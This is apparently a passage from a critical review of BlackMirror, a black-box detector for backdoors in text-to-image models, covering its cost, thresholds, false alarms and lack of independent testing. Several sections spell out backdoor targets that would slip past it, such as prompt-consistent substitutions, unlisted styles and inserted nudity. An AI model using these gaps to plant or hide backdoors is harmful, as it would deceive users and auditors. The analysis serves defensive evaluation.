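BlackMirror takes 25.48 seconds per request, compared with 23.96 for UFID. That includes verifying an average of 3.14 deviations, which takes about 16 yes-or-no questions across five pictures. The gap could be wider on a large server, because UFID can generate all its pictures at once, whereas BlackMirror has to examine the first picture before it can write the altered prompts. BlackMirror also costs more for a customer who pays by the image, since it generates six pictures and UFID generates five.

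### Dependence on the vision-language model

Li and colleagues name BlackMirror's reliance on a vision-language model as its main limitation, and expect detection to improve as these models do. Their tests may understate the problem, because they also used a vision-language model to label which triggered requests were successful attacks, with almost the same question that BlackMirror uses to verify an object. If the labeling model missed a small or badly drawn cat, the test would count the request as clean and score BlackMirror as correct for letting it through. Having people label the pictures would avoid this.

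The method is also sensitive to how confident the vision-language model is. Raising the threshold from 0.999 to 0.9999 reduced recall on the dog-to-cat swap from 90% to 50% without changing the false positive rate. A different model might give less extreme probabilities for equally good answers, so a defender who switched models would need to set the threshold again. Some commercial models return only "yes" or "no", without the raw scores that BlackMirror needs.

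Li and colleagues apparently chose the 0.999 threshold using the same test requests on which they report their results, which tends to make results look better. On the second set of targets, which is a fairer check, the average F1 fell by only one point. In the threshold tests, recall on the dog-to-cat swap rises from 84% at 0.99 to 90% at 0.999. A stricter threshold can't catch more of the same requests, so the two figures must come from different test sets and are a weak guide to the best setting.

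### Changes that the comparison allows

BlackMirror's worst result is its 52% recall when BadT2I turns motorbikes into bicycles. The word-matching rule may partly explain this, because the language model treats synonyms as the same object and people call both vehicles bikes. If the vision-language model lists a bicycle as a "bike", the language model may match it to the motorbike the user requested.

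The same rule could miss a target that fits the prompt. If a user asks for a man and the backdoor always supplies a particular politician, both lists contain a man, so the comparison finds no mismatch. Likewise, a backdoor that always shows one company's drinks can satisfy every prompt for a drink. A list of objects also doesn't record how many there are, so the comparison would miss the backdoor in Lin and colleagues' benchmark that turns one dog into three.

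BlackMirror depends on a list of expected attacks to detect changes other than objects. Its six styles include all three that Li and colleagues tested (black and white, pixel art and oil painting). A backdoor that gave every picture a stained-glass style would match none of the six, although the patch or object check might still flag something in the picture.

Harmful content can also fall outside the categories. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes backdoors that add nudity or violence to pictures from harmless prompts, on models including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX-1. BlackMirror might detect a new weapon, but a naked person still matches a prompt for a person. A service could catch such images with an ordinary filter for explicit content, which doesn't depend on identifying a backdoor.

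### Clean deviations that persist

BlackMirror depends on harmless deviations disappearing when the prompt changes, but some persist. A generator may nearly always put a saucer under a cup of coffee, even if the prompt mentions only the cup. Removing the window or the table from the prompt won't remove the saucer, so it looks as persistent as a cat inserted by an attacker's backdoor.

Missing objects can persist for similar reasons. The prompts in the VillanDiffusion tests describe crowded scenes, such as a handwritten letter folded on a tray. If the generator can't draw the letter, it will probably leave it out of all five new pictures too. Long prompts also contain more objects that can go missing, and BlackMirror raises an alarm if even one deviation persists. This may be why it flagged 28% of clean requests in one of those tests.

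A defender could run the same prompts through a second generator from an unrelated source. If both draw the saucer, this is probably common among image generators. A backdoor is more likely if only one turns the dog into a cat. This check would take more computation, and the defender would have to trust that the second generator had no similar backdoor.

The opposite error occurs if removing a correctly drawn object also removes the trigger, as could happen with the sentence-meaning triggers that Chen and colleagues studied. It could also happen with a single-word trigger. For example, one of Li and colleagues' VillanDiffusion triggers is "kitty", and its target is a picture of a cat. The language model could match the word to the picture, treat it as safe and delete it. The second VillanDiffusion test apparently used this trigger and still had a recall of 96%, so the problem must have been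 rare there.

### From 15,200 flags to 95 attacks

BlackMirror's false positive rate is still high for a service where triggers are rare. Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 requests contain a trigger. With its average rates for the first set of targets, BlackMirror would catch about 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 15,100 clean requests, so about one in 159 flags would be correct. UFID's figure was one in 614. NaviT2I's published averages give one in 110, so even white-box access doesn't solve the problem.

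A BlackMirror flag is more useful than a UFID flag, however, because it shows how the image differs from the prompt. A reviewer can dismiss a flag for an unrequested saucer in seconds, but has good reason to investigate if a cat replaced the dog in six pictures. The service can also search its logged flags for the same replacement in requests that share an odd character or phrase. Checking 15,200 flags by hand would still take 42 hours at ten seconds each.

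### No independent test so far

No purely black-box detector newer than BlackMirror is known, and no other team is known to have tested BlackMirror. *Backdoor Sentinel* argues that an auditor who sees only pictures has too few signals and faces too high a cost, so it proposes that auditors request noise logs from providers. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (April 2026) and *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (September 2026) both introduce white-box detectors and compare them with only one black-box detector, UFID.

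All of BlackMirror's published results come from the team that built it and are for Stable Diffusion 1.5. It is hard to predict how well the method would work on newer generators. They tend to follow prompts more closely, so fewer objects should go missing and false alarms should fall. But they also tend to produce less varied pictures from the same prompt, so the remaining unrequested objects may appear every time and cause more false alarms. Running BlackMirror on a few thousand ordinary prompts to a recent model with no known backdoor would show which effect is stronger, without the need to plant a backdoor.
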